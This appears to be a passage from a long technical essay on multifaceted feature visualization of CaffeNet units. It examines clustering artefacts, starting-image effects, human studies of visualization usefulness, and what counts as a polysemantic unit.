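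Suppose points in the same cluster are at a distance of 1 and points in different clusters are at a distance of 2. The silhouette score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, so the distances become about 10.05 and 10.20 and the score falls to about 0.015. By any ordinary standard the clusters have disappeared, but t-SNE draws the same map as before. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with some clustering, another dataset with as little clustering as one likes has exactly the same t-SNE maps.

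Distinct clumps on a map of bell pepper photographs therefore don't show that the photographs fall into clearly separate types. But a sharp division among the fc7 codes should usually be visible on the map, because earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues cite, established that t-SNE preserves clusters that are round and far enough apart.

False clusters affect a count of facets more than they affect the pictures. If MFV divides one continuous range of peppers into ten clusters, ten is not a meaningful count of facets, but the ten searches still start from different places. The resulting pictures may look almost the same, which a researcher can see, or they may show different parts of the range, which is also useful to know.

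### Clusters with the wrong photographs in them

A cluster can also contain images that don't belong in it. Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE often places extreme outliers in the middle of ordinary clusters. An unusual image, such as a cartoon of a pepper, could end up on the map among photographs unlike it, and might become one of the fifteen images in the average. One cartoon would not change the average much, but several would produce a blur of two types, much like the mixtures that MFV was meant to avoid.

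K-means has its own weakness, in that it tends to split a large group before it isolates a small one. For example, 1,274 photographs might lie evenly along a line from 0 to 10, while the other 26, or 2%, lie together at 14. K-means is designed to minimize the total squared distance from the photographs to their centres. With two clusters, giving the small group its own centre leaves a total of about 10,600. Cutting the large group in half and adding the small group to the nearer half leaves only about 3,700, so k-means splits the large group. The centre of the combined cluster is then at about 7.8, and the fifteen photographs nearest to it all come from the large group, so the small group gets no picture.

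Using ten clusters on a two-dimensional map gives a small group a better chance of getting its own centre, particularly if t-SNE has moved it well away from the others. It may still not get one, and this risk is greatest for the rare facets that an ordinary preferred image is also likely to miss.

Some triggers have no cluster because they don't appear in the photographs. *Feature Visualization* raises this problem for dataset-based methods in general, saying that they may separate facets more naturally but be less helpful for understanding how a network will behave on different data. It also says, without elaborating, that MFV had "limited success".

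### How many facets to look for

The researcher chooses the number of pictures, k. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune set it to 10 and leave open how many facets a unit really has.

Trying several values of k does not necessarily help. In the widely taught elbow method, the user plots the total squared distance to the centres against k and looks for a bend, after which extra clusters reduce the distance only slightly. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues that researchers should abandon the method because it has hardly any theoretical support. He adds that users should first ask whether k-means suits their problem.

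An elbow can seem to appear even when the data has no clusters. Suppose the points on a map fill a square evenly. Dividing the square into k equal smaller squares reduces the total squared distance to 1/k of its original value, so four groups leave 25% of it, nine leave 11% and sixteen leave 6%. A plot of this total against k drops steeply and then flattens, and a reader could easily see an elbow at around four.

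Later researchers have mostly set the number of clusters automatically. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try two to five clusters and keep the number with the highest silhouette score. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses the same score with another clustering algorithm. The score compares how close each point is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one, so it is undefined for a single cluster and can't show that a single cluster would have been better. The evenly filled square, for example, would get a positive score when cut into four, because most points are closer to the rest of their own quarter than to the points in the nearest other quarter.

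Bağcı and colleagues use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds densely packed groups, leaves out stray points, and infers the number of clusters from the data. The researcher still has to set a minimum group size, and a minimum of five will produce more facets than a minimum of fifty. The data alone can't determine whether red peppers on a plate and red peppers in a basket are worth treating as separate facets.

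## Class-output units: many appearances of one concept

For the bell pepper unit, MFV produced images of a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, some yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant, on a cutting board and against a dark background. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* presents similar sets of images for other class-output units, and many of these sets vary in more than colour. The movie theater images include the front of the building by day and by night, and rows of seats facing a stage. The grocery store images include rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront seen from the car park. The bow tie images show a tie on a white background, one person wearing a tie, two people wearing ties, and cats wearing ties.

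These units can be expected to respond to varied photographs. The labels cover all of these appearances, and CaffeNet's top five guesses include the right label for about 80% of photographs, which would be unlikely if each unit responded to only one appearance. The visualizations could give some indication of what in each kind of photograph matters to the unit.

### Grocery stores labelled as fruit

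When the researchers ran two of the grocery store pictures back through CaffeNet, its top guess was "custard apple" for one and "fig" for the other, with "grocery store" second both times. They attribute this to the training photographs. Many of those labelled "grocery store" show little except rows of apples or artichokes, so training pushes the grocery store unit to respond to produce.

A picture of fruit that activates the grocery store unit also activates the fruit units, usually more strongly. Suppose that 100 training photographs are filled with custard apples, 90 labelled "custard apple" and 10 labelled "grocery store". Training favours probabilities that match these proportions, so the best prediction for another such photograph is 90% custard apple and 10% grocery store. MFV maximizes the grocery store unit's raw score, even if other units score higher, so drawing more convincing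 fruit can raise both scores without changing their order. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* gives a similar example, in which a picture made for the hartebeest unit is likely to activate the impala unit strongly too, because the two animals look alike.

Networks often mislabel class pictures, and the errors are not always as informative as those for the grocery store. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) used the technique from *Feature Visualization* to make class pictures for ResNet-50, a newer image network. The network assigned only 21% of them to the intended class, and 29% when the pictures were made with MACO, a 2023 refinement of the technique. The researchers attribute the errors to irrelevant content that misleads the network. In the grocery store case, the wrong labels name the sort of thing that fills the training photographs.

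### Leopards and lizards

The ostrich unit had high activations for many photographs without ostriches, including photographs of leopards and lizards. This may partly reflect how MFV chose the photographs. For this unit, it used the validation set, which has about 50 photographs per class. If the researchers kept the top 1,000, as they did for hidden units, at least nine in ten had to show something other than an ostrich. Zhou and colleagues point out that when high activations are rare, most images above such a cut-off are only just above it.

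The cut-off can't explain everything, though. Even the nine photographs that most strongly activate a class-output unit usually include at least one from another class.

MFV also averaged images of these other animals and started the search from the averages. The search still often produced ostriches, including from an average of other birds and from one made mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. Perhaps those animals activate the unit because people photograph them on the same sort of grassy plain as ostriches, but the researchers did not test this.

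### How much of the variety comes from the photographs

MFV starts its ten searches from ten different images, so the ten pictures might differ even if the unit contributed the same thing to each. A simple case shows how. Suppose a unit's activation is just a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x, so that it has only one trigger. Every round of the search then adds the same amount, εw, whatever the image looks like. After T rounds, a search that started from x₀ has reached

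x_T = x₀ + Tεw

Two searches that started from different images still differ by exactly as much as they did at the start. Starting from ten different averages of photographs would therefore produce ten different pictures even for a unit that responds to only one thing, and all the differences would come from the photographs.

Real class-output units are not weighted sums of pixels, and MFV also smooths the image after each step. But smoothing does little to remove an overall colour, and total variation doesn't penalize a uniform red or brown tint at all, so colour is the weakest evidence of separate facets. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* says that for class-output and convolutional units, the search "stays near the initial image".

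One reply to this objection is that the search redraws a lot of detail. For example, it changed the number of ostriches and made a cheeseburger smaller than it looked in the average image. So the result is not a sharpened copy of the starting image, but a redrawn ostrich's pose and surroundings could still come from the photographs.

Content that the search adds to its starting image is better evidence of what a unit responds to than content it keeps. When a search on the fishing reel unit started from a photograph of a fish on grass, it added more fish, not reels. Fish therefore very probably raise this unit's activation. Anglers photograph their reels next to their catch, which would explain how the unit came to respond to fish.

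The searches that abandoned their starting image, such as those that turned wild dogs into ostriches, show that the starting image doesn't determine the result. They also suggest that some clusters don't correspond to anything the unit responds to separately. Searches on the bell pepper unit that began from stuffed or cut-open peppers seemed to produce whole ones. The researchers suggest that stuffing may have little effect on the unit, or that whole peppers may be so much more common in the training images that the search reaches them from almost any starting point. If the first explanation is right, stuffed peppers aren't a facet of the unit, even though they are a distinct type of photograph.

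It is also unclear whether the photographs of a class fall into distinct groups as the network represents them. Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, clustered the layer codes of each class in VGG16, another ImageNet network, and always found one dominant cluster containing most of the photographs. They concluded that clustering could not give the number of facets, and measured how spread out each class was instead:

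D = 1 − average of cos(aᵢ, v)

Here aᵢ lists which units in the layer are active for photograph i, v is the average direction of these lists, and cos is the cosine of the angle between aᵢ and v. If every photograph of a class activated the same units, D would be 0. The class "scale" had a high D and "indigo bird" a low one. Across the 1,000 classes, D correlated with accuracy at −0.52, so the network tended to do worse on more varied classes.

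Their codes came from an earlier layer than the one MFV uses and left out how active each unit was, which could hide some groups. Still, their result is a reason to read the ten bell pepper pictures as samples from a range of appearances rather than as ten separate triggers.

### Tests that could separate the two

The simplest check is to run the real photographs in each cluster through the network and compare the bell pepper unit's activations. If yellow and green peppers both activate the unit strongly, then it responds to both, whatever the synthetic pictures look like.

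To find out whether the content of the synthetic pictures comes from the unit or the starting image, a researcher would need to swap starting images between units. The code that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) released includes ten average images each for "bell pepper" and "movie theater", so both units could be run from all twenty. If the unit determines the picture, the bell pepper unit should turn cinema interiors into the same kinds of pepper it produces from its own starting images. If the starting image matters more, the results should keep the colours and layout of a cinema but have pepper-like skin. The ostrich searches that began from other animals come closest to this test, and they suggest that the unit determines at least the subject of the picture.

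Colour needs a separate test, because cinemas and peppers can both be red. The researcher could tint an average pepper image blue before the search. Bell peppers are not blue, so a blue pepper at the end would mean the colour came from the starting image, while a red or green one would mean it came from the unit.

### Pictures judged by eye

The 2016 evidence is almost entirely pictures. The researchers hand-picked the class-output examples in their supplement to show variety. They did not publish the activations the pictures produced, or count how many of the ten searches for a typical unit gave clearly different results.

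They were more careful when comparing MFV with earlier methods. They used classes already pictured in earlier papers, which left little room to choose flattering examples. They judged that MFV gave more natural colours and more coherent scenes, with fewer repeated fragments, and they called this judgement subjective.

Part of the improvement clearly came from the photographs. With center-biased regularization but no average image, the search produced a milk can with no relevant setting. When it started from an average image with a blurred brown surface, it produced a milk can on a table. The unit may have turned the surface into a table, but the brown was already in the average image. This also weakens the researchers' argument that the coherent pictures show how much the network has learned about the overall structure of objects, since the average image supplied some of that structure.

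*Feature Visualization* describes the same problem for methods that use a learned model of natural images. These methods give the most realistic pictures, but it can be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the image model. In their 2019 survey, the inventors of MFV preferred the pictures from their later image generator, which was again a subjective judgement. They wrote that methods for producing varied pictures, including their own, had had limited success and needed further investigation.

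### Whether such pictures help people predict a unit's response

A picture can look convincing without helping a viewer predict what the unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of this for units inside a network. They showed people reference images for one channel of InceptionV1, an ImageNet network, and asked them which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. The other photograph hardly activated it at all. The references were either synthetic images made with the technique from *Feature Visualization* or real photographs that activated the channel the most and the least. The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23.

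In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the main advantage claimed for synthetic pictures, which is that they show what causes an activation and not just what accompanies it. They made two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and asked 323 crowd workers which copy activated a given channel more. Someone who knows that the channel responds to a dog's eye should pick the copy in which the eye is still visible.

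| Test (guessing gives 50%) | Synthetic references | Photographs as references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment: nine strong and nine weak images | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment: nine strong and nine weak images | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment: one strong image | about 65% | 73% | not tested |
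| Zimmermann and colleagues: covered photographs | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Synthetic pictures helped in both studies, but photographs helped more in the first and about as much in the second. In the covering test, a simple rule that used no references, such as choosing the copy that left the main object visible, got 63% right. Five photographs and four synthetic pictures together did no better than either kind alone, which is discouraging for MFV because its pictures also appear alongside photographs.

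Neither study tested MFV or class-output units. The first used photographs from the extremes of a channel's activations, which made the task as easy as possible and may have favoured photographs as references. The second always used a square of one size, which could cover only part of what mattered.

A later experiment exposed a flaw in the first design. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the choice between two photographs but replaced the strongly activating references with mid-range ones, which should have helped very little. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a second network. They could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. Some of the correct answers behind the earlier 82% and 92% may therefore have come from elimination. But the condition with one strong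 image had no weak references, and photographs still did better there.

### Pictures that the network processes differently

The criticism then turned to whether the pictures reflect how a network handles photographs at all. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues began by showing that someone with access to a network can fake them. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from synthetic images and sent the two along different routes. The preferred images could then show anything, even the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

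Their test of an unaltered InceptionV1 is more relevant here, because CaffeNet was also unaltered. They made preferred images for InceptionV1's class-output units and compared the layer codes of these images with those of real photographs. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as two photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where photographs of cats had about as little in common with pictures made for the cat unit as with photographs of aeroplanes. It rose only in the last third.

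Pictures that start from an average of real photographs might score better on this test, but that could simply mean that the search preserved more of the photographs, so the test can't resolve the objection about starting images.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, the images that activate it most and least are not enough to predict its response to any other image. Two units can have the same most and least activating images even if one responds strongly to nearly everything in between and the other to almost nothing. The proof doesn't directly cover ten pictures, but an unrestricted function can also take any value between ten known points. The proof rules out a guarantee, which is compatible with the finding that the pictures help people somewhat in practice. The researchers recommended using such pictures to form hypotheses and other methods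 to confirm them.

More recent work has mostly brought in more real photographs. For a class-output unit, Görgün and colleagues take random photographs of the class and adjust an image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of the photographs, rather than maximizing the unit's activation. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the resulting pictures to the intended class. CLIP, a separate network, recognized the class in 67% of them, against 69% for real photographs and 13% for MACO's pictures. In a study, 58 participants also described the new pictures more accurately. But the photographs guide the whole search, not just its start, so a recognizable object is even weaker evidence about the unit.

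For each feature, Colin and colleagues showed people a synthetic picture, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature occurred. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Participants either clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph or described the feature in words. Across six networks, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 was chance. Because participants saw the synthetic pictures together with the photographs and heatmaps, the study can't show how much the synthetic pictures contributed. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since people were most confident about the features of a network called DINOv2, for which their clicks were the least accurate.

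## Hidden units: mixtures of unrelated things

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also ran MFV on hidden units. In conv1 and conv2, a unit's pictures all looked much the same. From conv3 on, they differed, at first slightly in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and eventually in the type of scene (for example, a close-up of an ostrich's face versus a pair of ostriches far away). In fc6 and fc7, a single picture often seemed to combine unrelated things. In fc8, each unit's pictures again showed different appearances of one concept.

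*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* found its strongest evidence of mixtures in the fully connected layers of a convolutional network, not in the convolutional layers. The researchers call the mixed units "amalgams" and do not use the word "polysemantic".

The conv1 result is a useful check on the method because a conv1 unit is known to have only one trigger, its own filter. Forcing ten clusters on such a unit evidently doesn't have to produce ten different pictures, at least for patches this small. The paper's introduction says that units at all levels are multifaceted, but the conv1 and conv2 pictures don't support that claim.

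The pictures become more varied from conv3 to conv5, which the researchers attribute to later units tolerating larger changes in the image. But some of the variety may come from the photographs, because searches on convolutional units stayed close to their starting images, and the larger patches of photographs that later units see differ more from each other to begin with. The researchers also hand-picked the units they pictured and showed four pictures for each, so the pictures illustrate the trend but don't measure it.

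Starting images can't explain the mixtures in fc6 and fc7 in the same way, because the searches in those layers started from very different images and ended with nearly the same image.

### A turtle with goggles and a yellow dog

The main example is unit 22 in fc6. The 15 validation photographs that activate it most include turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so the researchers suggest it may be best described as "something underwater". However, the clusters among its top 1,000 photographs also include bells, human faces and trucks. When the researchers started MFV searches from averages of these clusters, the searches consistently produced something like a turtle with goggles, even when they began from faces or cars.

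The cut-off could explain the bells and trucks, and some of the ostrich unit's leopards and lizards, so they may be weaker evidence than they seem. ImageNet has five labels for turtles, three for sharks, two for whales and one for scuba divers, with about 550 validation photographs in all, so at least 450 of the top 1,000 had to come from other classes. The researchers also tried keeping only the top 25 to 150 photographs. This didn't improve the pictures, and they don't report whether any bells or trucks remained.

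The search for images that activate unit 461, also in fc6, produced a yellow dog whether it began from a white photocopier or a truck. The main text describes the result as a single concept, but the supplement labels it "yellow dog+bathtub" and counts it as a hybrid. People photograph dogs in bathtubs, so the hybrid could be one familiar kind of scene.

The supplement also examines two fc7 units, numbers 159 and 466. Their searches also converged, each on a picture of one thing, an arch in one case and a quail-like bird in the other, although the photographs that activated the units were varied. The researchers say that many other fc6 and fc7 units behaved like these four, but they give no count.

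### Why the searches might converge

One would expect convergence from a unit that adds up its triggers, like unit B in the earlier example. The turtle with goggles could be a blend of several triggers, and the arch and the bird could each be the strongest of several triggers competing for space.

But searches on a unit with only one trigger would converge too. So might searches on a unit like A, if one peak attracts nearly all of them. That is less likely here, because the search that started from an average of car images ended on a turtle, and it should have had a good chance of finding a separate car peak if there were one. The result still doesn't show whether cars add to the activation or the unit only responds to something that cars and turtles share.

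The network's design doesn't settle the question either. An fc6 unit adds up weighted inputs from the last convolutional layer, so it could easily add up evidence for unrelated things. But a class-output unit also adds up weighted inputs, from fc7, and searches on those units mostly ended on different pictures.

The researchers tried to prevent the convergence by penalizing the search for moving away from the average image's layer code. Preliminary experiments brought no improvement. Success would have been hard to interpret anyway, as unit B shows. Its single peak is at (1.5, 1). Add a penalty of μ times the squared distance from the starting image s, and the search ends at

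x = (peak + μs) / (1 + μ)

With μ at 1, a search from the second trigger alone, (0, 1), ends at (0.75, 1), and one from the first trigger alone, (1.5, 0), ends at (1.5, 0.5). The unit still has only one peak, and the two results differ only because the starting images do, even though they look like different facets.

### Five explanations

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* first considers whether the clusters mixed photographs of different things. If an average contained both turtles and divers, the search might produce a picture that combined them, and dividing the photographs into more clusters should produce separate pictures. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the searches that began from faces and cars. If those starting images had so little influence, a purer average of turtles would probably not have had much more.

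Unit 22 may instead respond to several things that have nothing in common. Training may have produced this because later layers use the unit's output to recognize many classes. If so, each of these things should activate the unit on its own.

If the unit instead represents the abstract concept "something underwater", it should respond to most underwater scenes and much less to a turtle on land. This would explain its responses to the sharks and whales, but not to the trucks. The workshop version of *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* reports that the unit also responded to turtles against black backgrounds, so visible water doesn't seem to be necessary.

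The unit could also be detecting a shape. The researchers point out that most of the photographs contain a circular outline vaguely like goggles, at various sizes. A wheel, the rim of a bell and a human head would then activate the unit for the same reason. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) gives a similar explanation, a shared V shape, for a famous unit that responds to cats and cars. But a circle alone doesn't explain why the search kept producing a turtle. Something about the turtle probably raised the activation as well, perhaps only the curve of the shell.

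Finally, unit 22 may be part of a distributed code, in which the network represents a concept by a pattern of activations across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In that case, unit 22 may have no meaning on its own. Its top-activating images might be no more coherent than those for a random weighted combination of fc6 units. A researcher would then have to study many units together to make sense of any of them.

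The supplement calls the distributed code a "mutually exclusive" alternative, but it is not clear why. A unit that takes part in the patterns for both turtles and trucks would respond to both, as an amalgam does. A caption in the same paper also combines the distributed code with abstract concepts.

Altered photographs could help separate three of these explanations. The table shows the response that each would lead one to expect from unit 22.

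| Explanation | Turtle on dry land | Plain circle | Truck with its wheels covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amalgam that includes turtles and trucks | strong | weak | strong |
| "Something underwater" | weak | weak | weak |
| Goggle-like outline | strong if a round outline is visible | strong | weak if no other round outline is visible |

The researchers did not try such alterations. They used two existing techniques to look for the parts of unaltered photographs that activated the unit.

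### Tracing the activation back to the photograph

The first technique, deconvolution, comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It sets every other activation in the unit's layer to zero, then runs the network's operations in reverse to show which pattern in the photograph activated the unit. For the fc6 and fc7 units, the resulting images were so noisy that the researchers could not tell which regions mattered.

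Cleaner drawings might not have helped, because the outlines of objects in the photograph can reappear whichever unit the researcher selects. AlexNet has pooling steps that keep only the highest activation in each small neighbourhood, and deconvolution relies on a record of where each one was. That record comes from the photograph and preserves much of its structure. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They kept the record from one photograph and replaced the most active unit with another chosen at random, and then with a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The drawings barely changed, particularly in deep layers.

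They also used the drawings for the most active class-output unit to separate objects from their backgrounds. The results overlapped with the correct outlines by 48%, hardly better than the 46% they got by using the same blurred blob for every photograph. A simpler method, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the unit's activation, reached 57%. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) later concluded from a mathematical analysis that deconvolution partly reconstructs the photograph instead of highlighting what matters to the network's decision.

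Mahendran and Vedaldi say that activation maximization avoids this problem, partly because it starts from noise and partly because it recomputes the record as the image changes. Only the second reason applies to MFV, which starts from averaged photographs. That seems to have been enough for unit 22, judging by how far the searches moved from the faces and cars they started with.

The other technique was layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues published in 2015. It divides a unit's activation among its inputs according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) groups it with deconvolution, because the two differ mainly in how they pass contributions back through the layers.

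The resulting heatmaps for unit 22 highlighted the outlines of scuba divers, sharks and turtles, but also of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels. The workshop version of *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* says that the goggle-like circle was the most strongly highlighted part of all four synthetic pictures. It suggests that the unit may be an amalgam whose main facet is "turtle with goggles". The other version describes the heatmaps as hard to interpret and doesn't name a main facet.

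A heatmap alone could not have decided between these explanations, because it shows which pixels are important but not why. We would expect it to highlight a wheel whether the unit detects cars or circles. The highlighted circle in the synthetic pictures is no more conclusive, since the search put it there to raise the activation.

Both versions leave open whether the units really mix unrelated things, and say the evidence shows how little anyone knew about what hidden units in fully connected layers do.

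### Evidence from other hidden units

Four of the 8,192 units in fc6 and fc7 are too few to show much about how common mixtures are. Gale, Martin and colleagues, including Nguyen, studied far more units in AlexNet for *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). They used the later image generator to make 100 preferred images for each unit, and asked five or six people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common.

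| Layer | Units tested | Units for which at least 80% of people answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 4.3% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
| fc8 | 995 | 59.3% |

The low figure for fc6 is consistent with most of its units being amalgams but doesn't show that they are. The figure for conv5 is almost as low, and the 2016 paper did not report amalgams there. People had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit could fail without being a mixture. About 40% of the fc8 units also failed, even though each was trained to detect a single label, so some of the failures must come from the images or the judging rather than the units.

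Gale and colleagues also recorded activations for the 721,536 training photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Unit 1199 in fc6 responded to many photographs that did not show monarch butterflies, but it would look like a monarch detector to someone who saw only the 60 photographs that activated it most, because 59 of them showed monarchs. When the threshold was set to separate monarchs from everything else as well as possible, more than 99% of the photographs above it showed something else. The unit did not activate at all for 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs.

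That last figure is not as bad as it sounds, because fewer than 0.2% of the photographs were of monarchs, and even a fairly selective unit would respond to many more photographs of other things. Still, unit 1199 shows how much the cut-off can affect a researcher's impression of a unit, which is also a concern for unit 22. The things the 2016 paper lists from unit 22's top 15 photographs all belong underwater, and it mentions the bells and trucks only when describing the top 1,000.

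Similar mixtures appear in InceptionV1, a network with no hidden fully connected layers. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows a unit that responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments such as guitars. It describes the pictures from layer 5b, the last before the class-output units, as "mostly nonsensical collages", while those from the layer before it are often still quite specific. Pictures like these therefore don't require hidden fully connected layers, and a layer's closeness to the output may matter more.

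## Invariant, multifaceted and polysemantic units told apart

Whether unit 22 mixes unrelated things depends partly on what counts as related. Turtles and sharks both live underwater, but the connection between a turtle and a truck is less obvious. Researchers use several overlapping terms for units that respond to more than one thing, and some disagreements about mixtures are about what those terms mean.

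### Three definitions

A unit is invariant to a change, such as moving an object ten pixels to the left, if its activation stays about the same when that change is made to any image that strongly activates it. In symbols, a(g(x)) ≈ a(x) whenever a(x) is high, where a is the activation, x is the image and g is the change. A unit can be invariant to some changes but not others. A complex cell, for instance, tolerates changes in the position of the stripes it responds to but not in their angle.

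A unit is multifaceted if it has two or more triggers that look different but fall under one concept. The movie theater unit is an example if it responds to both the building's front and the rows of seats inside.

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to two or more things that no single concept covers. For example, a unit that responded only to dogs' faces and trucks would be polysemantic.

A researcher can measure invariance without deciding what counts as a concept, but the other two definitions require that decision. Many authors also use "multifaceted" more broadly. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines it in its glossary to cover any unit that responds to several different cases, with polysemantic units as one type.

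Some units in InceptionV1, for example, are both invariant and multifaceted. Over three layers, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways, each of which inhibits the other. Later units combine the two pathways and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Combining a pathway for dogs with one for cars would take much the same arithmetic. The resulting unit would be polysemantic only because we have a concept for dog heads in general but none for dogs and cars together.

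### How the word entered the field

In November 2017, *Feature Visualization* described some units as representing "strange mixtures of ideas" but gave them no special name. The name seems to have appeared the following March, when Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, wrote of "poly-semantic" neurons that respond to a mixture of ideas such as cats and cars. The hyphen and quotation marks suggest they did not expect readers to know the word. The term was still not standard a year later, when Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, called a similar phenomenon "multi-use" features.

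By March 2020, Olah and colleagues were writing "polysemantic" without the hyphen and had defined it in their glossary. They also explained why polysemantic units make a network hard to analyse. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a researcher has to consider 25 possible relationships instead of one.

"Polysemantic" is a slightly odd choice of word. Linguists call a word polysemous if its meanings are related, like the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river, so the term is closer to describing a multifaceted unit.

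Early papers often cited *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* for its method. *Feature Visualization* and Carter and colleagues both cite it as a way to get varied pictures of a unit, without connecting it to mixed units. Later papers cite it for the mixed units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites its supplement as evidence that neurons often appear to respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cite it alongside *Zoom In* for the same observation. Both papers use the word "seemingly", which is appropriate because the 2016 supplement left open whether the things were actually unrelated.

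### Four hard cases

The Halle Berry cell comes from a 2005 study by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues, who recorded from electrodes implanted in the brains of patients with epilepsy. Berry's face and her printed name both activated the cell. They look nothing alike but stand for the same person, so the cell is multifaceted, and the common concept evidently doesn't have to be visual. However, a recording session has time for only about a hundred pictures, which could easily leave out a second, unrelated trigger.

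The unit that responds to people and lions is channel 151 in conv5. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, found it with software that displays a network's activations live as someone moves in front of a webcam. ImageNet has no label for faces, but this channel responded to them across changes in size, pose and lighting. The nine training images that activated it most were all of human faces, yet it also responded to the faces of a cat and some lions. The word "face" covers all of these, but it is less clear that the unit is multifaceted in the narrow sense, because human and lion faces both have two eyes above a nose and mouth. If the channel detects that layout, it has one trigger and is invariant to species.

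The grocery store unit seems easy to classify because its label supplies the concept. The same is true of the restaurant unit, whose pictures show dining rooms and close-ups of plates of food. But if a researcher found an unlabeled hidden unit that responded to rows of artichokes, a cashier and a building seen from a car park, they might well call it polysemantic. Class-output units are therefore easier to classify than hidden units for a reason unrelated to how they work.

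"Something underwater" raises the opposite problem, that a broad enough concept covers anything. A useful common concept has to predict what activates the unit and what doesn't, and be simpler than a list of the triggers. "Physical object" covers turtles and trucks, but it would lead us to expect a strong response to nearly every photograph. "Turtle or truck" might predict the responses very well, but it is only a list. The bells and trucks count against "something underwater" unless unit 22 responded to them only weakly.

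### The argument for two meanings

The case for calling a unit polysemantic has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The unit responds strongly to A and to B.
2. No single concept covers A and B.
3. Nothing else that A and B have in common drives the unit.
4. Therefore the unit has two meanings.

The first premise can fail if a researcher counts weak activations. Yosinski and colleagues describe another conv5 channel, number 2, that responded most strongly to dogs' faces but also to flowers on a blanket. None of its nine top images showed flowers, although its preferred images partly did. The response to flowers may have been too weak to matter to the rest of the network, so dogs and flowers may not be a good example of unrelated triggers.

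When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. If the same is true of image networks, many of a neuron's apparent second meanings could be noise that barely affects the network's output.

Weak activations can matter in combination. Ten units with activations of 1 and weights of 0.3 contribute as much to a later unit as one unit with an activation of 3 and a weight of 1. Tigges and colleagues removed all the weak activations together, so their test accounts for this combined effect, but they tested only one language model. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) cites several studies in which a network could still recognize a concept after researchers removed units highly selective for it,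 so less selective units must have carried some of the information.

The objection to the second premise is that the researcher has divided concepts too finely. Someone who had words for human faces and lion faces, but none for faces in general, would call channel 151 polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues write that whether a unit is called polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may turn out to have something in common once a researcher understands the computation they support.

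Two categories may also be too few. The online post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reproduces a figure in which Mu and Andreas (2020) sorted units from vision models. Some units responded to related concepts, a substantial fraction responded to seemingly unrelated ones, and others responded to logical combinations of concepts. A unit that detects water unless it is blue does not clearly have several meanings, even though describing it takes several words.

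The third premise is the hardest to establish, because A and B might share a feature that nobody has thought of. Carter and colleagues found probable examples of this in InceptionV1. One detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top prediction changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and about two in five attempts produced the intended wrong label.

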